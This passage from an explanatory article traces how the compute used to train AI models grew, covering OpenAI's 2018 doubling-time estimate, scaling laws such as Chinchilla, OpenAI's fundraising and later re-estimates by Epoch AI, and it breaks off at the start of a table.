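The selection also leaves out anything companies kept secret. OpenAI thought some companies might already be training commercial products at AlphaGo Zero's scale, in which case the true maximum was higher than the chart showed. Secrecy has since become a bigger problem for this method, including at OpenAI. In *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, an interview for IBM, Sascha Brodsky dates the company's move away from open research to early 2019, after which details of its training methods became harder and harder to find.

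### Two estimates for AlexNet

OpenAI preferred to count a model's operations directly:

training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-add counts as two operations, and by 3 to cover the forward and backward passes. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds to process one image, and its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the set 90 times. Multiplying these numbers gives 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's total is 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the small difference probably comes from rounding in the published inputs.

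When a paper did not describe the model in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation. AlexNet's developers reported that training took "between five and six days" on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. OpenAI used 5.5 days and assumed that the cards achieved 33% of their peak, which gives 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 = 0.0057 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI rounded at an intermediate step and got 0.0058.

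The two results for AlexNet differ by 7%. Utilisation is the weakest input to the second method, because OpenAI based the 33% on its own experience rather than on measurements of each run. (It assumed 17% for CPUs.) The first method doesn't need this guess, so comparing the two results tests it. For AlexNet, the results would have agreed exactly at a utilisation of 31%.

OpenAI published both estimates for four other models as well.

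| Model | Task | Counting operations, petaflop/s-days | Chips and time, petaflop/s-days | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing networks | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

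The estimates agree a little less closely than they appear to. The published inputs for Seq2Seq multiply to 0.13 petaflop/s-days, not 0.085, which would raise the ratio to 1.4. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 50% utilisation. At the usual 33%, the second estimate would have been about 0.16, roughly half the first. OpenAI did use other values when it knew more about a run, so 50% may well be right.

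Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three. They used the first method for most papers and usually checked the estimate with the people who had trained the model. A few of the largest estimates needed bolder assumptions. For Google's Neural Machine Translation system, they knew how many GPUs had trained a research version and for how long. The production version had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it once instead of ten times, so its training must have taken 10 to 100 times as much compute. They took the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. The uncertainty in that multiplier alone could make the estimate wrong by a factor of about three, the largest error they aimed to allow.

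Two of the counting rules also affect what the trend means. According to the chart's original caption, preserved by AI Impacts, OpenAI counted an addition or multiplication as one operation whatever its numerical precision. A developer who switches from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and completes twice as many operations therefore appears to use twice as much compute. OpenAI also ignored ensembles, groups of separately trained models that combine their answers. Some research teams got their best published scores from ensembles, so the compute behind those scores was higher than the chart shows.

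### A 300,000-fold increase

The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That is about 18 doublings, which would take about 62 months at 3.4 months each, consistent with the five years between the two systems. The 3.4-month figure comes from a line fitted through all the models, and AI Impacts records the line's doubling time as 3.43 months. Amodei and Hernandez also described the trend more loosely as tenfold growth a year, which would mean a doubling every 3.6 months.

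The second decimal place means little. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were off by up to a factor of three, the doubling time between the two systems could be anywhere from 3.1 to 3.7 months. If AlexNet's were also off by up to a factor of three in the opposite direction, the range would widen to between 2.9 and 4.1 months. Fitting a trend through many models reduces the effect of an error in any one estimate, but doesn't remove errors that the estimates share. Still, no plausible error would lengthen the doubling time to two years.

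In the first version, OpenAI gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling for Moore's Law, which it said would have yielded a 12-fold increase over the same period. It later corrected the two figures to 3.4 months and two years, and a two-year doubling would have yielded a six- to seven-fold increase. The corrections made the contrast somewhat larger, but many people had already repeated the original numbers. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used 3.5 months and treated the finding as a sign, at first sight, that powerful AI was closer than its author had thought. The essay also discusses replies by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend.

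### Four eras of parallel training

OpenAI divided the growth into four periods, which show that developers moved up the curve by solving a series of separate problems.

| Period | Typical hardware for the largest results | Compute, petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon in machine learning | – |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs, each at 1–2 teraflop/s | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs, each at 5–10 teraflop/s | 0.1–10 |
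| 2016–2017 | Larger clusters, TPUs and faster connections | Not given as a range |

A teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s. Both ends of the compute range rose 100-fold between the second period and the third, or about tenfold a year.

Before 2012, training compute was limited because few AI researchers used GPUs. Between 2012 and 2014 they used them, but few had the software and equipment to train one model on many GPUs. From 2014 they could, mostly through data parallelism, in which each chip holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, and the chips then average their calculated changes to the parameters. Adding chips means averaging over more examples at each step, but past a certain number of chips the average barely improves, so extra chips do little to improve training.

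Researchers loosened that limit in 2016 and 2017. Some found ways to train on very large batches of examples without losing much of the benefit. Others used architecture search, which trains many candidate networks to find the best design. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which it played Go against itself, searched ahead for better moves than it would have chosen without searching, and learned to choose those moves directly. Thousands of machines can play separate games or train separate candidates at once, so these methods can use far more chips than ordinary training could at the time. OpenAI therefore said that the limits had risen "at least for some applications".

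The top of the 2018 chart is somewhat unrepresentative because whether experiments counted as training depended partly on whether they were automated. Neural Architecture Search, for example, trained 12,800 networks, and OpenAI's estimate covers all of them. If a developer had tried 12,800 designs by hand and published the best, the estimate would have included only one run.

OpenAI's worked examples support its view that the growth came mainly from using more chips in parallel. AlexNet ran on two GPUs for 5.5 days, while Neural Architecture Search ran on 800 for 28 days. The number of chips grew 400-fold, training time about 5-fold and peak speed per chip only 2.7-fold. Measured in doublings, the extra chips accounted for 70% of the growth between these two projects, the longer run for 19% and the faster chips for 11%. Two projects can't establish a trend, and Neural Architecture Search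 used an extreme number of chips in parallel, but developers could not have made this jump by waiting for a faster GPU.

### How far OpenAI expected the trend to go

Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years. Start-ups were designing chips especially for AI, and researchers could combine the new forms of parallelism, for example by using very large batches to train each candidate in an architecture search. But they expected cost eventually to limit the number of chips and physics to limit each chip's efficiency. They concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and added that past trends could not show how long it would last.

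They also thought absolute limits were far away, because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware and the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars. But if a run used $5 million of hardware in 2018 and that amount grew tenfold each year, it would reach $500 billion in 2023, half of the world's annual hardware budget. Price-performance improvements of 1.5x a year would delay this by only about a year. So the growth rate OpenAI measured could not have lasted even a decade without a revolution in hardware or an enormous expansion of the hardware industry.

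### The addendum on 1959 to 2012

OpenAI later extended its data back to the perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959. From then until 2012, the compute used in headline results doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's Law, and grew about a hundred million-fold in total. The doubling time of 3.4 months applies only from about 2012, and compute grew another 300,000-fold over the next five years.

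The older estimates are much rougher. Early computers differed widely in design and many papers left out how they were used, so OpenAI aimed only to get each figure right to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough for a trend this long, because a tenfold error at one end would only change the doubling time from 24 months to between 21 and 27.

The history of AI includes several "winters", periods when funders lost interest after disappointing results. OpenAI found that neither the winters nor the periods of excitement seemed to have much effect on the compute used for training. One explanation, which the data cannot confirm, is that researchers used whatever computer an ordinary budget could buy. If computers at a given price doubled in speed every two years, researchers could have kept up with the older trend without spending more, but not with the faster trend after 2012.

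The change of pace in 2012 is therefore stronger evidence than fast growth alone that developers' decisions mattered. But part of the acceleration may have been a one-time catch-up. AlexNet's developers used two consumer graphics cards for less than a week, though a well-funded laboratory could have bought many more. Researchers had been using far less compute than they could afford, and they could close that gap quickly once they had a reason and the software to do so. After that, their compute use could grow only as fast as their budgets grew and their chips improved. This is one reason to expect growth to slow. Later re-estimates such as *Compute Trends* could examine whether it did, using more models.

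### Where the name came from

Amodei and Hernandez called their finding a trend, not a law, and OpenAI did the same in the addendum. The name "OpenAI's Law" reached the public mainly through *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about the company by the journalist Karen Hao. According to the chapter-by-chapter summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, Hao attributes the name to Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders.

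In Hao's account, as summarised there, OpenAI began with talented people but no settled idea of how to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). Elon Musk, then one of its main backers, grew impatient as DeepMind won public victories such as AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol. Under this pressure, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, worked out a more definite plan, concluding that progress depended on scale and above all on compute. Brockman called the belief that the compute used by the most advanced systems had to grow extraordinarily fast "OpenAI's Law".

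Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 measurement reported how fast compute had grown. Brockman, on this account, went further and drew a conclusion about how fast it must grow for anyone who wanted to stay ahead. Hao reports that OpenAI's leaders then treated keeping up with the curve as essential, and that doing so cost more than donations could cover. Christopher Wink, in his notes on *Empire of AI*, writes that they wanted to follow the law "maniacally", and compares it to Moore's Law.

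The summary lists this belief before Musk's departure in early 2018, and so before OpenAI published *AI and Compute* that May. If that order is right, the company's leaders had already begun to plan around the trend when its researchers publicly presented it as an observation. This was not improper, but it means OpenAI had a stake in the growth it measured.

Hao is a critic of the company. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, says she first thought OpenAI were "the good guys" and changed her mind as she saw how many resources its vision required. The idea of leaders obsessed with a curve suits her argument that they chose the race for scale, but it is also consistent with their public statements. In a document that the economist Brad DeLong quotes, OpenAI's board said the company needed a new structure partly because it had become clear that "the most advanced AI would continuously use more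 and more compute", though the board did not give a rate of growth or name the trend.

OpenAI does not seem to have used the name "OpenAI's Law" in public. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the fall in the price of using AI was "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's Law, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI*. The magazine suggested calling this trend "Altman's Law". The price trend is separate from the rise in compute per training run, and either could change without the other.

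The name "OpenAI's Law" is rare outside Hao's book and writing about it. Researchers usually refer to the measurement by the title of OpenAI's analysis, as *On AI and Compute* and *Compute Trends* do. By contrast, "Moore's Law" has been a standard engineering term for decades, and journalists and Nvidia have used "Huang's Law" for several years. "OpenAI's Law" also has no agreed definition. It can refer to the doubling time of 3.4 months, to rapid growth in training compute whatever the exact rate, or to Brockman's belief that such growth is necessary. Someone could reject the 3.4-month figure and still accept the other two claims.

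### An observed trend, a target and a law

As an observed trend, "compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2017" describes only past training runs. New data from those years could change the figure, which OpenAI has already corrected from 3.5 months to 3.4. Slower growth in 2020 would not make the statement false.

People's efforts to reach a target can shape the data later used to test it. Suppose OpenAI raises money to keep its training runs on the curve, and its next model lands exactly on it. The company has met its goal, but the result is weak evidence that some independent force governs the growth of compute. Moore's Law changed in the same way when chip makers began to plan around it, although they had an industry of suppliers working to the same schedule, while OpenAI could set a schedule only for itself.

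Hao takes this argument further. In the words of the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, she concludes that the doctrine of scaling looks like a law of nature only because OpenAI and the wider industry made it "a self-fulfilling prophecy". That could be true of the years after 2018, but it does not explain the original measurement, because OpenAI found the trend in other people's work before it could do much to sustain it. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, and AlexNet, the starting point for the 300,000-fold increase, came from the University of Toronto three years before OpenAI existed. The strongest link between OpenAI and the early trend is Sutskever, who had helped to create AlexNet as a graduate student.

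A scientific law supports predictions beyond the data it was derived from, and normally comes with conditions under which it holds. OpenAI's doubling time does neither. Nothing about neural networks requires developers to use 11.5 times as much compute next year, and they could stop increasing it at any time. Moore's Law is not a law in this sense either, but it had been used to make predictions for ten years before Moore revised the rate, and the revised rate then lasted for decades. OpenAI's trend covered only five years when it was published.

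Wink notes that OpenAI's Law grew into "scaling laws", which are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its compute, data or size increases. Unlike OpenAI's Law, a scaling law does not describe change over time. It could remain accurate even if every developer stopped buying chips, and developers could keep doubling their compute for a while even if the extra training no longer helped. The two are connected because a developer who can predict how much a larger run will improve a model has a much better reason to pay for one.

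## Why developers chose to buy more compute, 2019 to 2022

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave developers a formula for estimating a language model's error before paying to train it. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

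When developers divide their compute between model size and data in the best way, the formula is:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ compute)^0.05

Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

The loss is a logarithm, so an 11% reduction from ten times the compute raises the probability the model gives the correct token by more than 11%. For a run of 1 petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 7%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.37 and raises the typical probability to over 9%, an improvement of a third. Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that a smooth fall in loss might hide large changes in what a model can do. They left open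 whether lower loss would keep leading to better results on useful tasks.

The trend was regular enough to be useful for planning. It held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the model's exact shape hardly affected it. A developer could therefore train a series of cheap models and extrapolate from their results to estimate how well an expensive one would perform. This was valuable because developers could usually afford to train their largest models only once.

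Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formula could not hold forever, because the next token is never fully predictable. They expected it to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 later in 2020. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 440,000 in 2024, so the original formula no longer applies to the largest models.

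### Chinchilla and the split between size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about five times as large and use only about twice as much data. Developers mostly followed this advice. They trained several of the largest models of 2020 to 2022, which had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens or fewer.

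Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this split by training more than 400 models. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text so that every run in a group used the same compute. A model that was too small could not learn enough from the text, and one that was too large saw too little of it. The lowest loss lay in between. They also fitted a formula to their results:

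loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The two exponents came out nearly equal, so the best use of ten times the compute is to multiply both model size and data by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

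Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, so it also took less compute to run. It trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. This was the only comparison they made at this scale, though the result agreed with their predictions from smaller runs.

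Chinchilla showed that developers had been wasting compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that Chinchilla's new split between model size and training data cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, rising to 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM. A developer satisfied with existing models could have used this saving to spend less.

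But under the new rule, a developer who wanted a larger model needed more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected how much compute it would take to train models of various sizes efficiently.

| Parameters | Training compute, FLOP | Compared with Gopher | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1x | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.9 × 10^24 | 6.7x | 3.7 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.9 × 10^24 | 17x | 5.9 trillion |
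| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 221x | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10^28 | 22,516x | 216.2 trillion |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and by this estimate its developers should have used 12 times as much compute on a model of that size.

### What researchers have revised since

Researchers still disagree about why Kaplan and colleagues arrived at a different split. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which made shorter training look worse than it was. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result by copying their settings. A later literature survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language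 Models with Momentum* (2026) attributes the difference to how they counted operations, raised the learning rate at the start of training, and tuned other training settings. It does not list the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed.

The two laws also seem to give different rates at which loss falls with compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares an exponent of 0.057 for Kaplan and colleagues with one between 0.155 and 0.178 for Chinchilla. Much of the gap arises because the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the part of the loss above E. If the loss is 2.4 and E is 1.7, for example, ten times the compute at an exponent of 0.155 cuts the remaining 0.7 by 30%, to 0.49. The total loss falls to 2.19, a 9% reduction, which is close to the 11% from the older formula. If the loss started at 1.9, the same increase in compute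 would reduce it by only 3%.

The Chinchilla split soon became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting parameters. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, cites later evidence that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the fixed-compute-budget method, the most widely used of the three methods for estimating the split. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula whose best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100 at the scale of today's largest runs. The best ratio is therefore much less certain than the rule suggests, though loss still falls as compute rises in all these formulas.

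Developers also have a practical reason to ignore the rule. The rule minimises the cost of training, but a popular model may cost more to run than to train. Many therefore train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on nearly 40 tokens per parameter.

### How OpenAI raised the money

OpenAI began raising money for compute before its researchers published the scaling law. OpenAI (2024) says that two of its founders planned to raise $100 million when they started it in 2015. By early 2017 the founders believed that artificial general intelligence would take vast amounts of compute and cost billions of dollars a year. Donors gave only about $135 million in total, a third of it from Elon Musk.

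OpenAI published this account in response to a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission, so it had an interest in showing that it needed investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same case in court, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But Musk's own emails support the claim about cost. In December 2018 he told OpenAI that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (also quoted in Fortune, 2024). A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

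In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the original nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, staff and AI supercomputers.

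Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, about seven times what donors had given. OpenAI (2019) wrote in its announcement of the deal that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". To pay for this, it planned to license some of its technology rather than build a product, which it thought would change its focus. In October, Altman predicted that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019).

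Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so the money OpenAI spent on cloud compute went back to its investor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the partnership had a clear commercial element from the start, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. He also testified that Microsoft gave OpenAI sharp discounts on computing. Rivals paying ordinary prices would therefore have spent more than OpenAI did for the same compute.

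Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. By 2021 it had much better evidence than in 2019, including the scaling law and GPT-3, and by 2023 it also had ChatGPT.

### Rivalry between laboratories

OpenAI's founders compared their budget with those of larger companies from the beginning. In 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. In early 2018 he argued that OpenAI's only chance of competing with Google was to merge with his company Tesla.

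Microsoft's leaders were worried about Google too. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email that later became evidence in a court case. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), discusses how far Microsoft had fallen behind. Scott had dismissed the rivalry between OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing at games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

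Scott wrote that examining the gap in training capability had made him "very, very worried". Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had had the model for at least six months before that. Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief the same day, writing that it explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI less than six weeks later. Confino (2024), in *Fortune*, credits the exchange with starting the company's investment in AI, although much of the published email is blacked out and those parts may contain other reasons.

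Apart from scaling laws, rivalry gives laboratories a reason to buy compute, because the value of a model depends partly on whether competitors have a better one. Each laboratory's purchases can therefore make the others want more. In 2019, in the announcement that opened it to investors, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues wrote of a "race to train larger and larger models", which they thought was making those models worse than they could have been with the same compute.

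In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the hardware used for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. A few years later, The Information reported that scaling laws had led developers to spend more than $100 million on training a single model.

### How cheaper compute can raise spending

A simple illustrative model shows how better hardware can affect a developer's budget. Suppose a developer buys C FLOP of compute at p FLOP per dollar, for a total cost of C/p dollars. The developer keeps buying until the value of one more FLOP equals its cost, 1/p dollars.

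Suppose first that the value of compute is a·ln C, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value. One more FLOP adds a/C, and setting this equal to 1/p gives:

C = a·p

If better hardware doubles p, the compute a dollar buys, the developer uses twice as much compute. Spending, C/p, stays equal to a.

Now suppose the value is A·C^b, where b is between 0 and 1. More compute still brings diminishing returns, but they diminish more slowly. One more FLOP adds b·A·C^(b−1), so the developer chooses:

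C = (b·A·p)^(1/(1−b))

If b is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling p quadruples compute and doubles spending. The developer buys so much more compute at the lower price that total spending rises.

| Value of compute | Compute when p doubles | Spending when p doubles |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the fall in loss | 1.9x | 3% lower |
| a·ln C | 2x | Unchanged |
| A·C^0.2 | 2.4x | 1.2x |
| A·C^0.5 | 4x | 2x |

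The first row uses the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues. If a model's value rose only in proportion to the fall in its loss, cheaper compute would slightly reduce spending. The scaling law therefore explains growing budgets only when combined with a belief about how much a lower loss is worth. For b to be 0.5, each 11% reduction in loss would have to make the model about 3.2 times as valuable. That is a strong assumption, but an investor could find it reasonable if they expected a somewhat better model to win most of a market.

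In the model, rivalry and optimism affect A, the overall value of compute. If b is 0.5 and A doubles while hardware stays the same, compute again quadruples, but spending quadruples too. A could also have risen while hardware improved. If p rises 1.5x a year, Epoch AI's recent estimate for price-performance, and b is 0.5, compute grows only 2.25x a year. For compute to grow at the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI measured for training compute, b would have to be about 0.72, or A would have to rise as well.

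This complicates any division of compute growth between hardware and spending. When p doubles and b is 0.5, compute doubles twice. The identity based on money assigns one doubling to hardware and the other to spending, although better hardware caused both. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much compute developers would have used if chips had stopped improving.

### The Jevons effect

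William Stanley Jevons described a similar pattern in *The Coal Question* (1865), arguing that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. A more efficient engine burned less coal for the same work, but it also made steam power cheap enough for many new uses, which could burn more coal than was saved.

In the spending model, compute corresponds to the work the engines did and money to the coal they burned. Buyers ordinarily use more compute when its price falls. The Jevons effect also requires their total spending to rise, so a 1% fall in the price must lead them to use more than about 1% more compute. This happens in the model when the value of compute is A·C^b, but not when it is a·ln C.

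The effect can also apply to compute when a better training method reduces the amount needed for a given result. If the Chinchilla split makes each FLOP as useful as four were before, a developer could reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute. In the model with b = 0.5, the developer would instead use four times as much compute as before, because each FLOP gives more value for its price. If value were logarithmic in compute, the developer would use the same amount as before.

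Training budgets did rise while compute became cheaper, as the Jevons effect would predict, but greater optimism among investors would have raised them too.

The spending model also treats p as independent of demand. But strong demand can lower p by letting sellers raise prices, and can later raise p by giving chip makers a reason to design faster chips and build more factories.

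## Whether compute use follows a steady trend: new measurements and tested forecasts, 2018 to 2025

OpenAI fitted its doubling time of 3.4 months to only 15 AI systems, and the largest of them, AlphaGo Zero, dated from October 2017. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data and found that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. Lyzhov put the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 at over two years, which is no faster than Moore's Law.

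Lohn and Musser (2022) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from GPT-3. In *AI and Compute*, they wrote that the doubling time of 3.4 months had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". (Their report, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, shares its title with OpenAI's analysis.) They compared GPT-3 with a trend line, whereas Lyzhov had compared it with AlphaGo Zero. The line was at about 20,000 petaflop/s-days when OpenAI released GPT-3, which took about 3,600 and so was roughly eight months behind. Extending the line back to October 2017 gives about 35 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700, which put it far ahead of the trend.

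Growth had therefore stalled when measured from the 2017 record, but had almost kept pace with the fitted line. With data on about 20 models, it was hard to tell which comparison was more reliable.

### A larger sample and a slower rate

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" models published between 1952 and 2022. Each model had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for example for its historical importance or for having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers used their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, because these had had little time to collect citations.

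They plotted the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the growth rate. To check how much the result depended on particular models and on errors in the estimates, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between a half and two.

Before 2010, compute doubled every 21 months, close to Moore's Law and to OpenAI's result for the early decades. For the 91 models from 2012 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months (95% interval: 4.9 to 6.7), or about 4.3x growth a year. Starting the series in 2010 barely changed the result.

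They also thought that the largest models had formed a separate group since late 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo appeared. Large companies had trained these models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute of the time. The group's compute doubled only every 10.7 months, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months (growth of 2.9x to 1.4x a year). A slightly different selection of models gave 9.9 months.

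The slower figure, a doubling time of 10.7 months, matters more for OpenAI's Law, which is about the largest runs. It is barely shorter than the 12 months of Huang's Law, so if it is right, compute for those runs grew little faster than the headline speed of a GPU. But it is based on just 19 models. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the group by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, and they said they were not confident that the largest models were a separate category.

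### Why the same history gives different rates

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months differs from the later estimate of 5.7 months mostly because the two cover different years. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017 as the successor to AlphaGo Zero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 models. OpenAI's measurement was accurate for the years it covered, even though it used half as many models. It describes the decade poorly because growth later slowed.

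The exact timing of the slowdown is harder to determine because it depends on where the series is split. After AlphaZero, the doubling time for all models was 4.5 months. With 3.7 months for the earlier part, both parts of the decade seem to have grown faster than the decade as a whole, which had a doubling time of 5.7 months. This is possible because the two fitted lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP, raised by DeepMind's huge Go programs, while the second starts among more ordinary models at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. A single line fitted to all the data is flatter than either because it includes that drop.

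The number of trend lines fitted also affects the estimated doubling time. The large models appear only from late 2015, so in a sample that ends in 2017 they all fall near the end and make a single line steeper. Sevilla and colleagues believed that OpenAI had mixed two groups in this way. When they left the large models out, the doubling time for the same period rose from 3.7 to 4.5 months.

Two of DeepMind's Go programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have an especially strong effect on the fitted trend because they used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's 2018 series, so it made the fitted line steeper. In any series that starts around 2016 or 2017, both programs come near the beginning and make growth look slower. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used for the largest models grew 3.3x a year after about 2018 with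 the two programs included, and 4.2x a year without them.

Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because it considers them untypical of modern machine learning. Most of their compute went into simulating games of Go to produce training data. This is reasonable, but anyone asking how much compute developers were willing to use on one project in 2017 would want to include them.

The original estimates for the two programs may also have been much too high. Epoch AI's database now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 of the figure implied by OpenAI's estimate, possibly because the new figure leaves out the simulated games, though that is a guess. On the new figures, AlphaGo Zero was never the largest run. Google's Neural Machine Translation system, from September 2016, held the record in 2017 at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

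This change affects OpenAI's growth rate surprisingly little. From AlexNet to the translation system, compute grew about 14,000-fold in four years, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. Lyzhov's result changes much more. GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as the translation system, which is a doubling every eight months between the two. On these figures, growth in the compute used by the largest systems slowed sharply after 2016 but did not stall.

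The estimated growth rate can also depend on which models are counted, even when the data and dates are the same. Sevilla and colleagues defined large models by how far they stood above the average for their time. Epoch AI later used a simpler rule, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out. The old definition gives growth of 3.7x a year on data from 2010 to May 2024, while the new one gives 5.3x on the same data.

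The growth rate also varies by field of research. Between 2009 and 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for image-recognition models. For game-playing systems the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the 95% interval was wide enough to include a decline in compute.

### Four to five times a year

By 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models published since 2010, more than three times as many as two years earlier. It measured compute growth for several groups of models.

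| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
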